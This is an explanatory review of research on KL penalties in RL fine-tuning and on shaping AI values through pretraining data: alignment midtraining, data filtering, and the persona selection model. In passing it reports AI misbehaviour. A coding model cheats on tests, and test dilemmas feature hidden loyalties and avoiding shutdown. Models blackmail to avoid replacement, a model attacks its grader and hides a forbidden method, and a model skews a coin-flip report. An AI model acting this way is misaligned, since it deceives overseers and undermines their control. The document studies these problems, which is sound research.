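Dropping the KL penalty did no harm when the program checked the outputs, but it ruined the model when the judge scored them. In a similar experiment with a smaller model, the outputs filled up with extra brackets and invented formatting tags that raised the judge's score. The KL penalty helped less there, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2% with the judge, and it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when a program checked the outputs. The case for dropping the penalty therefore doesn't carry over to rewards for helpfulness, honesty or good writing, which no program can check exactly.

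### Limiting drift from the sampling model

Many recipes without a reference model still limit the size of each update by comparing the model in training with the copy that generated the answers. In large training runs, some machines generate answers while others update the weights, so the weights may have changed by the time an answer arrives. The two groups of machines can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. These mismatches matter more in long tasks. Lambert reports that in TMax, instability increased once agents took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5.

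TMax leaves a token out of the update if its probability differs too much between the two copies. It tests the difference between the probabilities, whereas older algorithms use their ratio, which is unreliable for rare tokens. If a token's probability is 0.0001 in one copy and 0.001 in the other, the ratio is 10 but the difference is only 0.0009. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio is 2 but the difference is 0.3. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 filter tokens for the same purpose.

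Because developers keep replacing the copy of the model that generates the samples, this limit resembles resetting the reference every few steps. It makes individual updates more reliable but doesn't limit how far the model eventually drifts from the original. Both this limit and the KL penalty are called "regularisation", so a training recipe can be heavily regularised and still include nothing intended to preserve the original model's behaviour.

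### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than supervised training does, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning without the penalty. They tested dozens of models, trained with different settings, on six benchmarks of existing abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of these abilities as they improved on the new task. The supervised models lost much more, especially when the new task was maths.

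If the reward is either 0 or 1, a model can be improved by sampling answers from it and keeping only the successful ones, in their original proportions. The resulting model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any model that always succeeds. That divergence is again log(1/s), where s is now the starting model's success rate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the closest fully successful model that the network can represent.

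As β goes to zero, the optimum of the penalised objective approaches that of the unpenalised one, so in theory training with no penalty gives nearly the same result as training with a tiny one. Real training can give a different result, as it did when GX-Chen and colleagues' models settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed many complete training runs, so they used a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. Many solutions to this task are equally accurate, but some are much further from the original network than others. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothes.

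The R² of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting comes from this experiment, with the divergence measured on the digits alone. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Both KL figures use the divergence from the original model to the trained one, the opposite direction from the usual penalty, though on the digits the usual direction accounted for almost as much, 93%.

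Two further tests suggest that staying close to the original model is itself what reduces forgetting. In the first, the researchers chose supervised labels to give the fully accurate solution closest to the original, and supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, they compared four methods on the chemistry task. The methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to the original, whether or not they also used wrong answers. The researchers don't know why a larger KL divergence on one task damages abilities on another, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

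None of this shows that training without a penalty preserves good values. One of the six benchmarks tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but none tests whether it refuses harmful requests, flatters its users or treats groups of people fairly. Average scores on such tests could also stay level while a dangerous behaviour that was once rare became common.

The closest successful model also inherits the starting model's ways of succeeding, including any cheating. The coding model in the earlier example, which passes every test but cheats in 25% of its answers, is only 0.9 nats from its starting model, so a developer watching the KL divergence would see nothing unusual. To reduce the share of cheating answers, the developer has to change the reward or start with a model that cheats less.

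## Changing the pretraining data instead of the penalty

A KL penalty can preserve only what the reference model already contains, and even models trained without one tend to stay fairly close to their starting point. Developers who dislike a base model's tendencies can instead change its pretraining data. This affects everything they later build from that base model, including the reference model and often the reward model, which would otherwise inherit preferences like those that separate Llama from Gemma. Changing the data matters most when two answers earn the same reward, because the penalty then preserves the reference model's odds of giving one answer over the other.

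### Measuring the alignment prior

Web text contains novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A base model continuing a text as "an AI assistant" may draw on these descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that the model draws on.

One experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage known as midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter replaced documents about AI or sinister nonhuman minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic news articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems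 chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The bad option always brings some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the team generated around 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These are the rates at which the base models chose the bad option:

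| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean only that it had no settled preference. Adding thousands of documents about bad AI for each article question raised the rate on those questions by just 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions. The documents about good AI lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm.

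The results for the filtered model are also ambiguous. The model chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model, but scored higher on a questionnaire about traits such as manipulativeness and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave, which made its answers closer to random.

The main effect, a drop in the bad option's rate from 45% to 9%, raises the odds of the good option from 1.2:1 to about 10:1. By the formula for the optimum, if the ordinary model were the reference, the reward would have to favour the good option by 2.1β to produce the same change.

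### After post-training, and at what cost

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 comparisons. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about good AI. The model pretrained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

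These figures probably understate what post-training can do. The safety examples covered toxic text and dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking by AI systems. DPO also keeps a model close to its reference, which here was trained from the same base model. The team did no reinforcement learning.

Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth or so of base-model training, used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and captured most of the benefit. In base models, adding them late had a larger effect than adding them throughout. After post-training, models that had seen the good documents throughout chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in an extra stage covering the final 1% of training. (The 9% above came from tests with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.) A developer can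 therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating a full run of about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout training and to 47% with late insertion. Accuracy on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74% with documents throughout, and the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 53% to 47% with late insertion. The team trained each model only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on bad examples.

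### Where the effect fades

A model that has read thousands of documents about a dilemma can easily answer a question about it, and even the textbook questions had the same writer and two-option format as the others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests more distant behaviour. The team trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the good or the bad documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training that might hide a difference.

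As expected, the model trained on good documents scored highest on the original two-option questions, and the one trained on bad documents scored lowest. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher.

The difference between the models trained on good and bad documents mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, where they scored similarly on all but two of the chat tests. The model trained on good documents was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the model trained on bad documents did better on hard dilemmas about human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model with no such documents. On tasks where the models acted as agents, including programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

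OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The test used only one dataset, added late in training, but it does show that a better score on questions about fictional AI systems is weak evidence of better behaviour in an agent.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training overrides such documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. A 110-billion-parameter model first read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13%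 when 164 of the examples (2%) instead showed the clerk violating the charter to choose the cheaper crew.

Those 164 examples made up only two per cent of the total, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. In Bayesian terms, examples that fit both motives equally well leave the prior odds unchanged. If each conflicting example were only twice as likely under profit-seeking as under the charter, 20 of them would cancel prior odds of a million to one in favour of the charter. Good pretraining documents therefore help most where later training provides no evidence either way. Reward training often does provide evidence. For example, when a coding environment rewards cheating, every successful cheat favours one motive over another.

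In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. The effect also varied with the kind of training that came next. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

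Describing rules also helped less than demonstrating them. When the final examples covered five of the charter's clauses, the large model obeyed the two missing ones 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without demonstrating them. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, in an artificial setting, and they expect AI companies to have better methods. They also cite a more favourable result from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents about a constitution, a written statement of the model's intended values, improved conduct on unfamiliar agentic tests and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

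### Values from the first token

OpenAI's team had wondered whether earlier insertion would last better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Minder and colleagues added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents, split evenly by volume of text between harmful and benign documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the document in light of a constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both were then trained on conversations written in the same assistant's voice.

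Early comments improved scores on questions about the constitution and choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, while late comments had little effect on either. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late model, like an ordinary model, ranked learning and creativity highest. On the dilemmas, early insertion beat late insertion by about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and by 19 points in the larger model. But late insertion worked as well or better for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

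This seems to conflict with the success of late insertion in *Alignment Pretraining*, but most of the test questions in that paper closely resembled the added documents. Recent exposure may be enough for situations close to the training text, while values that carry over to new situations may need to develop alongside everything else the model learns. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the later conversations didn't match the assistant in the comments. They did not test whether the benefit survives heavy reinforcement learning.

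### Filtering, marking and rewriting harmful text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut the model's above-chance accuracy by about a third. No test of harmless abilities showed a significant loss.

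Finer filters may remove more unwanted knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens slowed a 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medicine, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would. The effect was larger in larger models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents filtering as a safeguard for models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can undo a refusal more easily than restore missing knowledge.

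These filters remove knowledge, however, and a model without information about nerve agents can still lie to its user. Removing every example of bad conduct may also be counterproductive. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues kept undesirable text but marked it. Their method, conditional training, puts a special token before each passage to indicate its quality, and developers supply the token for good text when they use the model. Chen and colleagues object that the model still learns the harmful material, so a determined user might extract it.

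*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrites harmful material instead of only discarding it. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that models become safer when their data include toxic content, because they learn to represent what they should avoid. This would fit their own results, in which the good documents worked much better than removing text about AI. Those documents often describe an AI system that considers the bad option and rejects it.

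### A human prior from which post-training selects

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that ordinary pretraining already teaches a model human norms, because the model needs them to predict human text. To predict how people respond to a broken promise, it has to represent what a promise commits someone to, and to make sense of an excuse, it has to represent the standard that someone failed to meet. A program built to maximise a score could understand these norms and ignore them, but a language model's competence consists largely of applying them. On this view, post-training works with so little data because it selects from good conduct that the model already represents.

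The essay argues only that models' failures are likely to look human. It concedes that base models inherit the full moral range of human writing and that anyone can steer them towards harmful text. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. In testing, the model tried to attack another model that was grading its work, and in rare cases it hid its use of a forbidden method by solving the problem again in a permitted way. The essay compares this behaviour to that of professionals who cut corners under pressure, and recommends the same remedies, such as clearer instructions and better review.

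Cosmos Institute also cites a study of strategic games in which base models predicted human choices better than post-trained ones by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1 when play lasted several rounds. This supports the claim that the prior is human, but not that it is good. Elasticity, which the essay also cites, is a problem for the optimistic reading because fine-tuned models would drift back towards base models that often comply with harmful requests. Cheating also need not be learned from humans, since agents trained without human text exploit flawed scores in simple games.

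*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write it. This would explain emergent misalignment, because insecure code that nobody asked for suggests a malicious or careless author, while the same code written on request suggests only obedience.

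Measurements inside models support this account. In misaligned versions of GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. More strikingly, when researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding better AI role models to the training data.

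The three researchers are unsure how complete the account is. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in its favour. Post-training can also change more than the Assistant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write the user's turn instead of the Assistant's and report a coin flip that would decide its next task. It gave an 88% probability to the result that led to a task it preferred, and 1% to the result that led to helping poison a city's water. Networks can also learn to pursue goals without human examples, as chess programs do, so reinforcement learning at a much larger scale might produce goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers did not find that the account predicted behaviour less well, but they think it could in future.

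### Beyond the human examples

In the forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the persona account for the sake of argument but expects it to fail for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), because no such AI wrote any of the training text. Even novels about kind superintelligences were written by people, so they contain no superhuman reasoning for a model to learn from.

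In Bostock's argument, a reasoning model proposes possible actions, compares their results and picks one. Its persona can influence both what it proposes and what it picks. A friendly robot that wants coffee won't propose kicking a baby out of the way, or will reject the idea when it considers the outcome. Heavy reinforcement learning on maths and code improves this search, and Bostock expects it to build concepts that no human author had. The persona's values then have to extend to choices that the human examples don't cover. People extend their values by revising their goals as their picture of the world changes, but rewards for correct answers don't reproduce that process. Bostock therefore expects the resulting values to differ from anything people would endorse on reflection, even if the persona began as an excellent person.

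In the comments on the post, one reader replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superhuman examples either, so the argument also counts against that route. Another didn't expect a sudden break, because a model trained in stages would carry its motives forward as it became more capable. On this view, the danger is a persona that only pretends to be good until it has enough power.

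The trading clerk experiments give Bostock's argument some support, since reinforcement learning without a chain of thought nearly erased the charter's influence while leaving the model able to recite it. OpenAI's results are mixed. Reasoning training outweighed the effect of the documents, as the argument would predict, but as it continued, scores improved on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, even without safety training. One would expect those scores to fall if reasoning training were already eroding a good human prior.

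Developers could also avoid the need for superhuman examples by aligning AI systems that do safety research at roughly human level, and then having those systems work on aligning superhuman ones. The training text does cover how researchers of human ability behave. But the plan still depends on the persona surviving the reinforcement learning that makes the systems capable of research.
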